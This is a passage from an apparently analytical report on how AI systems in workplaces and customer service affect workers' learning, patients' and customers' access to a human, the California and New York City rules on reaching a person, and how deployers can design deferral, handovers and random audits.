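Five of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed worked with AI in what the paper calls a "manager" role, meaning that workers normally followed its output and needed a reason to depart from it. Two of the five worked for a restaurant or retail chain where software assigned people to stations. One said he missed his connections with managers and co-workers now that they interacted much less. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers had fewer chances to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how things were done.

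The same worker said staff followed the system for a while after someone came to check, then went back to doing what they preferred. To a manager this is non-compliance, and a supply chain analyst in the study complained that people who ignored the software's output broke "everything for everyone else". A manager could not tell from the assignment records alone whether the crew's arrangement was better or just more comfortable.

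These interviews help describe what might be lost, but they are weak evidence of how much is lost. Only five people worked with AI in this role, and the researchers did not measure how often those people had talked to colleagues before or test what anyone had learned.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed a larger group for longer, spending a year with 42 cancer specialists and administrators at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. The software drafts a plan for how much radiation to deliver and where, and staff review and adjust it. The researchers conducted 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which people described their thinking as they worked.

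With the software, treatment planning became about 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, but staff began to check less thoroughly. One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the treatment plans, had usually drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand but now often stopped after one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less skilled at planning without the software. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan by hand, it took longer than it used to and they felt uncomfortable.

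This is reasonable evidence that some experts noticed their skills fading, but the exercise was informal and very small. The researchers also discussed skill erosion with participants throughout the year, which may have made people more likely to notice and report it. The study gives even weaker evidence on whether juniors learned less from seniors. Ehsan and colleagues worry that newer dosimetrists will never develop a firm grasp of manual planning, and they raise mentoring as a concern but did not measure it.

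The American support agents seem to have had the opposite experience. The assistant sometimes broke down for minutes or hours, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues check how agents managed without it. Agents who had used it for about three months handled chats faster during these failures than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only one month, or who usually ignored its suggestions, showed little improvement. The failures were rare and the estimates are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that agents had learned something they could use on their own.

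Differences between the two jobs could explain this. Many support agents were still learning, and they had to read each suggestion, decide whether to send it and see how the customer responded. The dosimetrists already knew how to make a plan, and the software gave them a finished one they could simply approve. An AI system may therefore help beginners learn but let experts get out of practice. The evidence from the support agents is also stronger, because it comes from timed chats rather than self-reports.

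Staff can also create new occasions to learn. At the cancer centres, one physicist ran a weekly contest in which colleagues tried to predict the software's plan, and the closest guess won a free coffee. Another made at least one plan a week without the software. The researchers also added a display, visible only to clinicians, of who had changed a plan, when and why. It let people see colleagues' reasoning they might otherwise have missed. These examples don't prove that people learned as much as before, but they show that the loss is not inevitable.

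New kinds of helper can also appear. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the Dutch police, who had begun using software to predict crime. The predictions were hard to interpret, so the police created a role for people who explained them to managers. These people gained considerable influence over how officers worked. The useful knowledge had moved to a different group of people, as with the discretion that Pääkkönen and colleagues traced.

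### Asking a colleague or asking a chatbot

Workers may also choose to stop asking colleagues for help because a chatbot is easier to ask. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports an experiment in which people became less willing to ask colleagues for help after using language models for work tasks. It also describes earlier research by Zhai and Qu, who found that people who ask AI feel more independent and less indebted than those who ask a colleague, and that these feelings make them more likely to ask AI again.

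This experiment provides direct evidence about one step in the argument, and it is better evidence than a survey that AI use was the cause. But it measured intentions, and someone who says they would not ask a colleague may still call one when the bank is about to close. A fall in requests also benefits the colleague, who is interrupted less and may have more time for problems the AI cannot solve. To show a real loss, researchers would need to count who asked whom before and after a company adopted AI, and check whether anyone then missed something important.

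Employees can also take an IT problem to a public chatbot. If Dana pastes an error message into one and its advice works, she saves time and the service desk has one fewer ticket, but it also has no record of the fault. Like her call to Tom, this bypasses the desk, but after the call at least Tom knows that something went wrong.

Suppose an update breaks the same program for 40 employees in one morning. If all of them open tickets, the help desk can see the pattern and withdraw the update. If 30 of them get a fix from an outside chatbot, the help desk receives ten tickets and may treat the fault as minor. Using the chatbot is sensible for each employee, but it hides most of the cases from the help desk. The company's own AI assistant would also have 30 fewer examples to learn from.

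When people go elsewhere for help, the record of their problems is missing, but how much harm this does is uncertain. Ticket counts cannot measure it, because a fall in tickets after staff start using chatbots could mean that faults are rarer, that people are fixing them alone, or that they are putting up with them. Harm is plausible, and it is likely to be greatest when a fix works for one person and causes trouble for others. For example, an outside chatbot might correctly tell Dana how to create a new signing key but be unable to warn her that the bank still has the old one on file.

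## Case reports and laws on reaching a human

An employee who gets IT advice from an outside chatbot can usually still go to the service desk, but a patient who can't get past the AI system on a doctor's surgery phone line may have to travel there in person, change doctors or give up. Reports in 2025 and 2026 describe what happened to people who couldn't get through, and lawmakers have begun to require companies to offer a way to reach a person.

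### Calls and chats that never reached a person

Some general practices in England use an AI receptionist called Emma, made by QuantumLoopAI, to answer the phone. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a report by a local patient watchdog, explains that such systems pick up at once, ask why the patient is calling and write down the answers. A member of staff then reads the request and decides what to do. Emma makes no medical decisions, but a caller it can't understand may never reach the person who makes them.

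This happened to a 71-year-old woman in South Yorkshire who was recovering from a stroke. The BBC reported her case and other outlets retold it. *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026) reports five failed attempts to book an appointment. According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, the stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. She could grip the phone with only one hand and relied on speakerphone, which Emma asked her not to use. She moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system.

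Emma apparently did not have the fact that explained both problems, but the surgery may have had it. Since 2016, an NHS standard has required practices to identify and record patients' communication needs. Healthwatch Doncaster found that every surgery using such a system can keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a person, though almost no patients know about it. Better speech recognition would have helped this woman, and adding her number to that list might have helped too.

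Other patients had similar problems. Healthwatch Rotherham found that Emma worked poorly for people with regional accents or speech impediments, and another patient reported hanging up and not bothering to book. QuantumLoopAI replies that callers can request a human at any time and that over 90% of patients say things have improved. Even if accurate, that figure may leave out the people who hung up, depending on whom the company asked.

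A patient in Healthwatch Doncaster's report was in serious pain, and her surgery's app had offered her an appointment a week away, so she rang. The automated system kept repeating itself, and when she explained her symptoms it told her to go to an emergency department. She hung up in tears, and the surgery counted her call as answered in its figures. The advice may have been medically sound, but she wanted to be seen at the surgery that day, and only the staff could arrange that.

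*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes the clearest case of software that detected a problem but did not act on it. Hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account of $125. The company's AI assistant replied that it could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. This happened four times. A better classifier would have made no difference, because the assistant had correctly classified the case as beyond its abilities and the connection to a person was missing or broken.

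Software can also lose a request after accepting it. The South West Clinical Senate (2026), an NHS advisory body, cites a report from Healthwatch Hertfordshire that AI receptionists on WhatsApp had lost or closed patients' requests. A closed request may look finished to a supervisor even though the patient is still waiting for a reply.

### Two surgeries that went back to receptionists

In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones describes visiting Gordon House, a London surgery that had decided to stop using Emma. Its receptionists had been taking 350 to 400 calls a day, and five of its last six recruits had left. Before buying the system, the surgery consulted other practices, set up a trial phone number and trained its staff.

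At first, Emma ended the 8 a.m. rush, when 25 people would call at once. But it only read out the questions from the surgery's online form and recorded the answers. It transcribed the name Peter as "Pizza". If a patient requested medication, it did not prompt them for its name, so a receptionist had to ring back. Patients grew frustrated and learned how to make Emma transfer them to a person. The phone queues returned, and some people began turning up in person.

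A current language model could easily ask which medication a patient needs, but it might not satisfy callers who kept telling Emma, "I don't want to speak to you!" Gordon House remains open to other software. It now promotes its online form so that receptionists have more time for people who can't use the form, and its doctors like an AI tool that writes up their consultations.

A second surgery in Healthwatch Doncaster's report had adopted Emma because it could not recruit or keep receptionists. Patients who couldn't use the software began arriving before the doors opened at eight, and they took the same-day appointments while others were still answering Emma's questions on the phone. The callers complained of queue-jumping, and patients became more aggressive towards the receptionists. The surgery stopped giving out same-day appointments at the desk, which removed the only route that worked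 for people who could not manage the phone. It has since turned Emma off but still has too few staff.

Other surgeries have kept their systems. At one in Barnsley, staff morale "went through the floor" at first and the manager wanted to stop, but six months later she said she would do it again. Healthwatch Doncaster thinks the successful surgeries are those where somebody reads the system's output, reports mistakes and checks that the fixes work, which it considers a full-time job. This is plausible, but it is based on few surgeries, and those that can spare someone for the job may have been better run to begin with.

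These cases can't show how often AI receptionists fail. Healthwatch Doncaster acknowledges that people tend to contact it when something has gone wrong, although many patients, especially younger ones, told it they preferred the new system. Calls that go smoothly also seldom make the news. But many failures go unreported too, because patients who move to another surgery don't appear in their old surgery's complaint figures. Nobody knows whether these gaps, taken together, make the software look better or worse than it is.

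AI receptionists can talk with patients in other languages and give the doctor an account in English. This could be an important success for the many patients who now depend on a relative to call for them. The relative may not know the patient's history, or may be the last person the patient wants to tell, so an AI receptionist could pass on more than the relative does. At one surgery that Healthwatch Doncaster spoke to, nobody knew whether anyone had ever used the translation function.

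### How people get past the software

The simplest tactic is to keep asking for a person. The suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery can set how many times a caller must ask before being transferred. Surgeries can also choose phrases that trigger an immediate transfer, such as saying that the surgery asked them to ring back. A caller who learns such a phrase has a reason to use it even when it isn't true, like the patients who wrote "complex patient" on triage forms.

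Others switch channels. Cellan-Jones used an online contact form to get around Emma, while other patients went in person. Consumer journalists also share advice. In *The 5 fastest ways to get past AI customer service chatbots*, Caswell (2026) tested popular tricks on companies including Amazon, Walmart and AT&T to find out which worked.

These tactics favour people who know about them. Older patients told Healthwatch Doncaster they were afraid of saying the wrong thing and being cut off. One patient said it "should not be a guessing game" and that the weakest would fail.

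A supervisor can learn only a little from such tactics. A log may show that a caller asked for a person three times, but not whether the caller had a complicated problem or just dislikes talking to machines. As the tactics become better known, more people with simple problems will use them, so a request for a person will become weaker evidence of a complicated problem. These accounts also don't show how many callers try to get past the software or how many succeed.

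### Why giving up counts as a success

Customers who give up count towards the deflection rate and a similar measure that some companies call "containment". *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a post by the AI support software company Unless, points out that a team can therefore raise its deflection rate by making the route to a person harder to find.

Suppose 1,000 customers use a company's chatbot in a week. It solves 600 of their problems, 100 people give up, and 300 reach staff. The deflection rate is 70%. The company then moves the staff contact link to a page that few people find, and half of those 300 customers give up instead. The deflection rate rises to 85%, although the chatbot solves no more problems and 150 more people go without help.

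Managers don't need to intend this. If they test two versions of a chatbot and keep the one with the higher deflection rate, they may choose the one that is harder to get past. If customers later leave or call back as a result, it is difficult to trace this to the chatbot.

The people who give up may also be very different from those who stay. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes from an anonymous comment to New York City's government about a pharmacy's AI phone system. The customer had to yell at it for more than four minutes to leave a message with information the pharmacy needed to fill a prescription. If there was a problem with the dose or the insurance, the customer had to go to the pharmacy in person or give up on the medicine. Someone with an ordinary repeat prescription might never discover this fault.

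### New rules in California and New York

California has passed AB 1609, which gives customers of large companies a way to reach a person. Its text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). New York City proposed a broader but weaker rule on 20 October 2026. Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026) and Brinsa describe the proposal.

| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
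|---|---|---|
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | Still a proposal in mid-November 2026 |
| Who must comply | Companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue | Any company doing business in the city |
| Route to a person | Customers can ask for one in ordinary words or through a menu, during business hours | The city presumes that a company offering no such route is breaking the rule, but the company can argue otherwise |
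| Waiting time | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | An estimated wait, or an alternative such as a callback if the queue is too long |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each further violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 for each further violation |

The California law requires only a "good faith effort" to meet its time limits, and a company can satisfy this by adopting commercially reasonable standards designed to comply. After a customer reaches an agent, the company must also try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer stuck with a chatbot cannot sue under it.

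The law would not apply to most of the failures described above, even if they had happened in California. A local doctor's practice earns far less than $500 million, and hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, including appointments. PayPal is large enough, but the law covers only services that customers pay for and excludes those with a free option, so it is unclear whether the law would help someone in Pollick's position.

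Rick Chavez Zbur, the assemblymember who wrote the bill, originally wanted a five-minute limit. According to GovTech, lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, objected that strict limits on hold times would push agents to hurry through complex problems. This concern is reasonable because staff often adjust their work to what their managers measure. The final limits are looser than the ones the coalition opposed.

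Lawmakers also dropped a requirement that companies set up a process for complaints from customers who could not get help from an agent, which was in earlier drafts of the bill according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). This requirement may have mattered more to anyone supervising a chatbot, because the complaints would have recorded some of the people whom the deflection rate counts as successes.

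New York's proposal applies to any customer service system in which technology does substantially all the communicating, so it covers old phone menus as well as AI. Companies would have to tell customers they are dealing with a machine, and could not repeatedly and unreasonably send them to irrelevant menus or give them wrong answers. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that companies would have to connect people to a human quickly if a chatbot couldn't help. Brinsa's more detailed account describes a weaker duty. If nobody is available, a company could offer a contact form or an email address instead, and software might process those messages too.

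The proposed fines are small for a large company, but WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, notes that the city's consumer protection agency can also demand documents and ask a court to order refunds.

### European law

EU law does not give consumers a general right to speak to a person. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to provide contact details that let consumers reach them quickly and communicate efficiently. A German consumer association argued that Amazon broke this rule by not displaying a phone number. As Unless explains, the EU Court of Justice decided in 2019 that traders do not always need to provide one. Online chat or a callback service can be enough if it allows quick and efficient contact and customers can easily find and understand it.

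According to Unless, a good chatbot could meet this test, but one that users cannot get past might fail. This is a sensible reading, but the court did not rule on today's AI agents. The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may address the question, though it had not published a proposal when Unless wrote in October 2026.

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight, which is different from a customer's access to a person. Organisations that use a system the Act classes as high-risk must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. Software that triages emergency patients counts as high-risk, but The Next Web notes that a phone line for booking appointments does not. A booking line can still keep a seriously ill person from reaching a doctor, as the patient in Doncaster found.

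### Whether the person can do anything

The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) said when he introduced AB 1609 that customers deserved a human "who can understand their situation and help solve the problem". The final law defines a customer service agent as a person who provides customer service or support, but sets no requirement for what that person must be able to do. A company could connect every caller within 15 minutes to someone who reads out the chatbot's answer and has no power to change it.

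The woman in Indiana who missed her welfare interview because she was in hospital reached a person but still lost her benefits. The bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could talk to customers about a refused loan but had little opportunity to record the circumstances behind the refusal.

Other laws do require the human to have authority, but only for certain decisions. From January 2027, a Colorado law will let people ask for human review when an algorithm makes an important decision against them, in areas such as credit, housing or employment. According to Elliott, the reviewer must be trained and able to overturn the decision. The EU's data protection law has given people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions since 2018. Elliott points out that laws of this kind would not have helped Pollick, because a hacked account is not a "consequential" decision.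 The software had not made a decision that anyone could review.

The person who takes over also needs to know what has already happened. AB 1609 does not require a company to give that person a record of the earlier conversation, so a customer may have to start again after waiting 15 minutes. At Gordon House, Cellan-Jones watched a senior receptionist read Emma's transcript of a call from a man in his late seventies. She decided he should be seen fairly soon, rang him and booked an appointment for a couple of days later. She had the authority to book and could ask him about anything Emma had missed.

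A person with less authority can still be useful. They may understand speech that the software can't, notice that a caller is frightened, or know which colleague to ask. A law that guarantees more than this would be hard to write, because the authority an agent needs depends on the problem. A prosecutor can use phone records to check whether a company connected a caller within 15 minutes. To find out whether the agent could have returned Pollick's $125, the prosecutor would have to examine what the company allows its agents to do.

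## How deployers can design deferral to humans

A company that wants people to reach someone who can solve their problem has to decide which cases its software should hand to a human. Researchers have studied this decision since 2017 under the name "learning to defer". The methods they have developed work best when the software can detect that a case is risky. When the software never receives the decisive fact, the company needs other ways for the case to reach a person.

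### When to pass a case on

The basic rule compares two expected losses. If *x* is the information the software has and *c* is the cost of a person's time, the software should defer when:

E[loss from the software's answer | *x*] > E[loss from the person's answer | *x*] + *c*

Earlier systems received a fixed penalty for each case they declined to answer, so whether they declined depended only on their confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that somebody still has to decide those cases, and that this person may be good at some and bad at others. For example, a model that looks for skin cancer may have low confidence on melanomas without pigment. It should pass them to the doctor if the doctor is better at spotting them, but answer despite its low confidence if the doctor is even worse. Madras and colleagues proved that the older method gives the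 same result only in special cases, such as when the person is equally reliable on every case. They tested their method with simulated decision-makers because real data on people's decisions were hard to get.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad and the expert's time is free, the software should ideally defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software's best answer. They also showed that training the model first and adding the deferral rule later can be a mistake, because a simple model may use its limited capacity on cases the expert would have handled anyway and do badly on the rest. This problem matters less to a company that buys a capable language model, but the company still has to choose a deferral rule.

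Staff can usually take only some of the cases. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that the best policy under such a limit is to send staff the cases where a person would reduce the expected loss most. These are not necessarily the cases where the software is least confident, since a person may find those just as hard.

More recent work models the choice more realistically. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers the choice among several experts, as when Tom knows the payroll program and a colleague knows the printers. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a system can pay for an expert's answer and correct it before using it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the queue that builds up when software passes too many cases to people.

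Madras and colleagues, like Mozannar and Sontag, allow for a person who has information the model lacks. But the software has to decide whether to defer before it has any of that information, which Mozannar and Sontag describe as the hard part.

### A confidence threshold and a missing fact

Suppose an error costs a company 200, having a person handle a request costs 10 and, for simplicity, the person makes no errors. Deferring to the person then saves money on average whenever the model's chance of error is above 10/200, or 5%. For one type of request, the model's estimated chance of error is 3%, so it answers without deferring.

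But in 4% of these requests, a fact that nobody entered makes the model's answer wrong, independently of its other mistakes. The answer is right only if neither problem occurs, so the true risk of error is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96), or about 6.9%. Answering therefore costs an average of 13.76 per request, while deferring would have cost 10. *Act or Escalate?* found that overconfident models act on answers they should escalate, but this model need not be overconfident in the usual sense, because its 3% estimate of error may be fair given the facts it has.

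If the company learned that 6.9% of these answers fail, it could correct the estimate and send every such request to a person. It still wouldn't know which 40 requests in 1,000 have the missing fact. The people making the requests might know, or might at least notice that the answer doesn't work. The table shows what happens if they can switch from the software to a person and 30 of the 40 do.

| Policy for 1,000 requests | Handled by a person | Errors | Total cost |
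|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers everything | 0 | 69 | 13,760 |
| People handle everything | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 30 people with a missing fact leave, and so do 30 others | 60 | 38 | 8,180 |
| 30 people with a missing fact leave, and so do 470 others | 500 | 25 | 9,940 |

Each person with a missing fact who leaves saves the company 190, because it spends 10 on handling instead of losing 200 to a certain error. When anyone else leaves, the company loses only 4, because spending the 10 also removes a 3% risk of losing 200, an expected loss of 6. The exit therefore saves money overall even if as many as 47 people use it unnecessarily for each one who needs it.

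The case for sending everything to people depends much more on the assumed numbers. If staff get 2% of cases wrong, deferral costs 14 instead of 10, slightly more than letting the model answer. If instead the model's own risk falls to 1%, the true risk is just under 5%, and the model should answer by default. The exit would still be valuable, because about four-fifths of the model's errors would then come from missing facts.

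### Exits, handovers and the people who receive them

The example supports an exit to a human that does not depend on the model's confidence. An exit helps only if someone is free to take the case, understands it and can act on it. The other choices in this table follow from those requirements.

| Design choice | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| An exit that a user or supervisor can trigger | Emergency doctors and child-welfare staff used relevant facts that their software lacked | Good evidence of the need, but no study compared the same system with and without an exit |
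| Early handover | Alibaba's customers gave low ratings after late handovers | Suggestive, because the experiment did not vary the timing |
| Transfer of the case history | Hospital specialists found a chatbot's referral reports useful in a randomised trial | Fairly good, though the usual report was almost empty |
| A recipient with authority to act | A woman in Indiana reached a person and still lost her benefits | A clear example, but not a measure of how often this happens |
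| A named owner | Making one AI agent responsible for safety helped teams of agents | Experimental, but the teams included no people |
| Reserved staff time | Mathematical models of queues | Strong reasoning, tested only in simulations |

The company should build the exit into ordinary program code, so that the language model cannot talk a user out of it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer service agent that works partly like this. A language model chooses whether to answer, ask a question or hand the customer over to a human, but fixed code enforces the handover rules and limits how many times the agent can ask for clarification. After launch, reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of its conversations accurate, compared with 79% for the older system. The new system differed in many other ways, so this does not show that the handover rules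 helped. Wu and colleagues also did not measure what happened to customers afterwards.

Software can also trigger a handover before a customer gets angry. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second program that monitors an agent and brings in a person if the agent keeps repeating an action, takes unusually long or meets a task that needs careful judgement. A limit of three repetitions would have triggered a handover from the PayPal assistant that made the same offer four times.

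Xu's own test is weak evidence for the idea. The agent succeeded in 84% of runs with the monitor and 76% without it. But only three of the 517 monitored runs led to a handover, and only one of those counted as a success, so handovers cannot explain the improvement. The recorded times for all 517 runs add up to less than a tenth of a second, so no person can have taken over.

Whoever receives the case also needs the facts the software has gathered. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give an example with four equally likely diagnoses. A patient's vital signs narrow them to two, and the patient's spoken history narrows them to a different two. If the software sees only the vital signs and the doctor hears only the history, accuracy is 50% whichever of them decides. Anyone with both facts can always identify the diagnosis.

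Pugnana and colleagues conclude that software should sometimes ask an expert for the missing fact and then decide itself, instead of handing over the whole case. In their experiments, this beat ordinary deferral when experts could supply more than just an answer. The same reasoning supports giving the doctor the vital signs. Xu suggests handing over the original request, the conversation, any partial results, the current state of the task and a short explanation of why the agent stopped. Dana's ticket could tell Tom which checks the agent had run, so he wouldn't have to repeat them.

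Giving staff the authority to act on requests mostly takes preparation. Before launch, the company can list the actions that requests are likely to need, such as reissuing a key or refunding a fee, and check that someone on each shift has permission to take them. It can also make one person responsible for each case until someone else accepts it. Otherwise the agent may record a handover while the next team assumes the agent still has the case.

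### Letting an agent declare that it should not decide

When an agent stops without an answer, the log may not show whether it crashed, ran out of time or stopped because the decision wasn't its to make. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes an open protocol for work that people and AI agents share, with a standard set of messages that distinguishes these cases.

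Under CHAP, an agent that should not decide sends an abstention with a category, such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies or a limit on its authority. Coordinating software records the abstention in a permanent log and escalates it to a suitable person or group. The categories could help a manager choose a remedy. An agent that often abstains for insufficient evidence may need another data source, while one that often abstains for lack of authority may need more permissions or a quicker route to someone who has them.

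CHAP also lets an agent ask a person one short question without handing over the whole task, much as Pugnana and colleagues recommend. The question comes with a few possible answers, a deadline and a default in case nobody replies. In one illustration, an HR chatbot asks whether parental leave is the same for adoption, and an HR specialist picks an answer in 30 seconds. The default is to treat the case individually. A cautious default matters because busy staff will not answer every question in time.

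When shifts change, one person proposes a transfer with notes on each task, and the next person accepts it. The notes might warn that an agent drafted a reply from an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve the reply. This gives each task an owner and keeps the warning from getting buried in a chat channel.

The protocol was still a draft in June 2026, and Shahid and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Nobody had yet compared its results with ordinary practice. Structured reviews could overburden staff or encourage them to approve things mechanically. A permanent log may also conflict with people's legal right to have their data erased.

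A request like Dana's looks routine when the deadline is missing, so the log will contain no abstention for it. A low abstention rate can therefore mean that the agent handles its work well, or that it fails to detect when it lacks information it needs.

### Measuring failures that the log does not show

A company that checks only the cases its software passes to humans learns little about how well the software handles the rest. Saketos and colleagues study a system with this problem, which receives the correct answer only when it sends a case to an expert. If the model happens to do well on the first few cases at some confidence level, the system may stop deferring such cases and never get the evidence that would have corrected its estimate of the model's accuracy. Their algorithm therefore starts with a lower estimate than the results so far suggest, and defers more cases until it has enough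 evidence.

They proved that this approach soon performs almost as well as a system that knew the model's accuracy from the start. But they assumed that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy doesn't change. In a real office, a software update can create a new kind of fault overnight, so some checking has to continue.

The easiest check is to count repeat contacts. The count should include every channel, because someone the chatbot didn't help may phone next time. It will still miss people who gave up or asked a friend.

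A random review of closed cases can find some of those people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random to track trends, even if others are chosen because they look risky. If a share *f* of cases has failed, the chance that *n* random reviews find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 95% chance takes 43 reviews at the 6.9% failure rate from the earlier example, and 299 if only 1% of cases fail.

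Estimating the failure rate takes more reviews than finding a single failure. About 400 would give a margin of error of roughly 2.5 percentage points, enough to tell a 6.9% failure rate from the model's reported 3%. Catching nearly every error takes far more. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) compares ways of choosing which AI decisions people should check. Random checks can guarantee that no more than 5% of decisions are unchecked errors, whatever the AI's accuracy, but only by covering 95% of decisions. Choosing cases by the model's confidence is meant to avoid many of those checks. But a company that checked only low-confidence cases would miss requests like Dana's, so it should also check a random sample.

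Reviewers should contact the person who made the request, because the log may not contain the fact that made the answer wrong. They can ask whether the problem went away and whether anyone else helped. When they find a failure, they should also look for the step that caused it. When Wu and colleagues replayed 309 past queries, their system retrieved the right help article among its top 50 results 97% of the time but ranked it first only 56% of the time. Switching to another language model changed the accuracy of the final choice by less than one percentage point, so they worked on the ranking instead.

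The company should count bypasses separately, starting before launch, while people still use the old routes. For two or three weeks, Tom and his colleagues could record each call and whether the caller had a fact the form couldn't take, needed an action the software couldn't perform or just wanted a quicker answer. The company could then estimate how many hard cases are missing from its test data. The count will be rough, because busy people forget to record calls and helpers may exaggerate how much others need them.

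CHAP includes a "shadow" mode that logs an agent's answers without sending them to customers. Staff can compare these answers with their own before launch. If they also enter the problems they solved by phone, the test will cover some cases that would otherwise never have reached the agent.

The company should repeat the count after launch and interview some of the people who still go around the system. If calls to Tom have dropped by half, only they and the people who stopped calling can say whether the agent now solves their problems.

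### Digital desire paths

Planners sometimes pave "desire paths", the tracks people wear across grass when they leave the pavement. *Digital Desire Paths* (Wiesche, Böhm and Schermann, 2024) uses its title phrase for a process in which designers watch how people work around software and change the software in response. The study covered a hospital and a carmaker, using 28 interviews and observation of people at work.

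The hospital's privacy policy prohibited doctors from taking patient records out of its information system, but doctors copied records to USB sticks to finish their paperwork at home with their families. When the IT department disabled the USB ports, the doctors emailed the records to themselves. The department could not block email because the doctors needed it for other work.

By then the doctors had begun marking especially sensitive records with a tick box they called the "VIP flag", and had informally agreed to keep those records in the hospital. The IT department accepted this compromise. Wiesche and colleagues found no further workarounds and concluded that the risk had fallen considerably. But they did not measure privacy breaches, and the doctors were still breaking the policy whenever they took other records home.

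The carmaker's engineers switched between workstations all day and left them logged in to avoid typing passwords. The company then required an ID card in each machine. Engineers reported their cards lost, left the old cards in the slots and used the replacements. IT staff responded by inspecting the offices, confiscating cards and calling in their owners. The inspections deterred most engineers but led some to hide the workaround by breaking their cards so that the piece in the slot was hard to see.

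Wiesche and colleagues suggest that strict hierarchies tend to suppress workarounds, while organisations that share power more widely tend to learn from them. This is plausible, but they had only one example of each. Both cases also involved a conflict between security and convenience, not a fact missing from a form. A missing fact may be easier to deal with, because the company can easily add a field for the bank's deadline, and Dana loses nothing if it does.

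Designers should not turn every common workaround into a feature. They should first ask what people were trying to do and whether the organisation wants to help them do it. For the nursing-home staff who split drug doses, the remedy may be a faster way to reach a pharmacist.

Watching workarounds can easily become surveillance. Wiesche and colleagues point out that software can log each step a user takes and when. At the hospital, someone in IT described asking a doctor about files copied at 10:30 on a Friday night. That person sympathised with the doctor, but another manager could use the same log to discipline them. At the carmaker, people told the researchers far more about their workarounds once the audio recorder was off.

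A company that wants honest information can count problems without recording names, tell staff what it records, and keep the results out of performance reviews. Leaving out names makes it harder to ask follow-up questions, so the company should ask for volunteers to interview. It cannot promise to ignore everything it learns, because some workarounds put people in danger. But it can usually start by fixing the cause, such as a broken scanner, without finding out who worked around it.

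### What easy exits cost

Deferral can overload the staff who handle the deferred cases. Saketos and colleagues show that the cost of deferring a case includes the extra waiting it causes. Suppose staff finish one case in each time period, each waiting case costs 1 per period, and nine cases are already in the queue. If no more arrive afterward, deferring another case costs 10 in waiting and 10 in handling. Deferral is then worthwhile only above a 10% risk of error, so the software should keep the requests with a 6.9% risk. In their simulations, rules that ignored the queue performed much worse when staff could not keep up.

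This is a sensible way to limit the cases that software refers to staff by itself, but a poor reason to stop people from asking for a human. The software cannot tell which people have the fact it is missing, and a day may be busy because an update has broken payroll for everyone. A better response is to show the expected wait, offer a callback and reserve some staff time for people who leave the software. On quiet days, staff can use that time to review closed cases.

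An easy exit from an automated system to a human can let pushy people get ahead of others. It is fairer to rank all requests in a single queue, so the exit should let people explain their case to a staff member without automatically giving them priority. The staff member can then move urgent cases up. The company should also avoid requiring a special phrase or a dramatic reason, because that would reward exaggeration.

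The savings from letting people switch to a human are the hardest part of the cost to judge, because the company can see the staff time it spends but not the errors it avoids. Managers may therefore hide the option even when it saves money. The random reviews can correct this by estimating how often the software fails people who don't switch. Where the law requires a route to a human, managers can't remove it, but they still choose how many staff to assign to it.

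An easy exit sometimes costs more than it saves. If an error in the earlier example cost 20 instead of 200, each person who left with a fact the software lacked would save the company only 10, and each person who left without one would cost it 9.40. The exit would then save money only if at least about half the people who used it had such a fact. The case for an easy exit is therefore much stronger for payroll faults than for questions about the canteen's opening hours.
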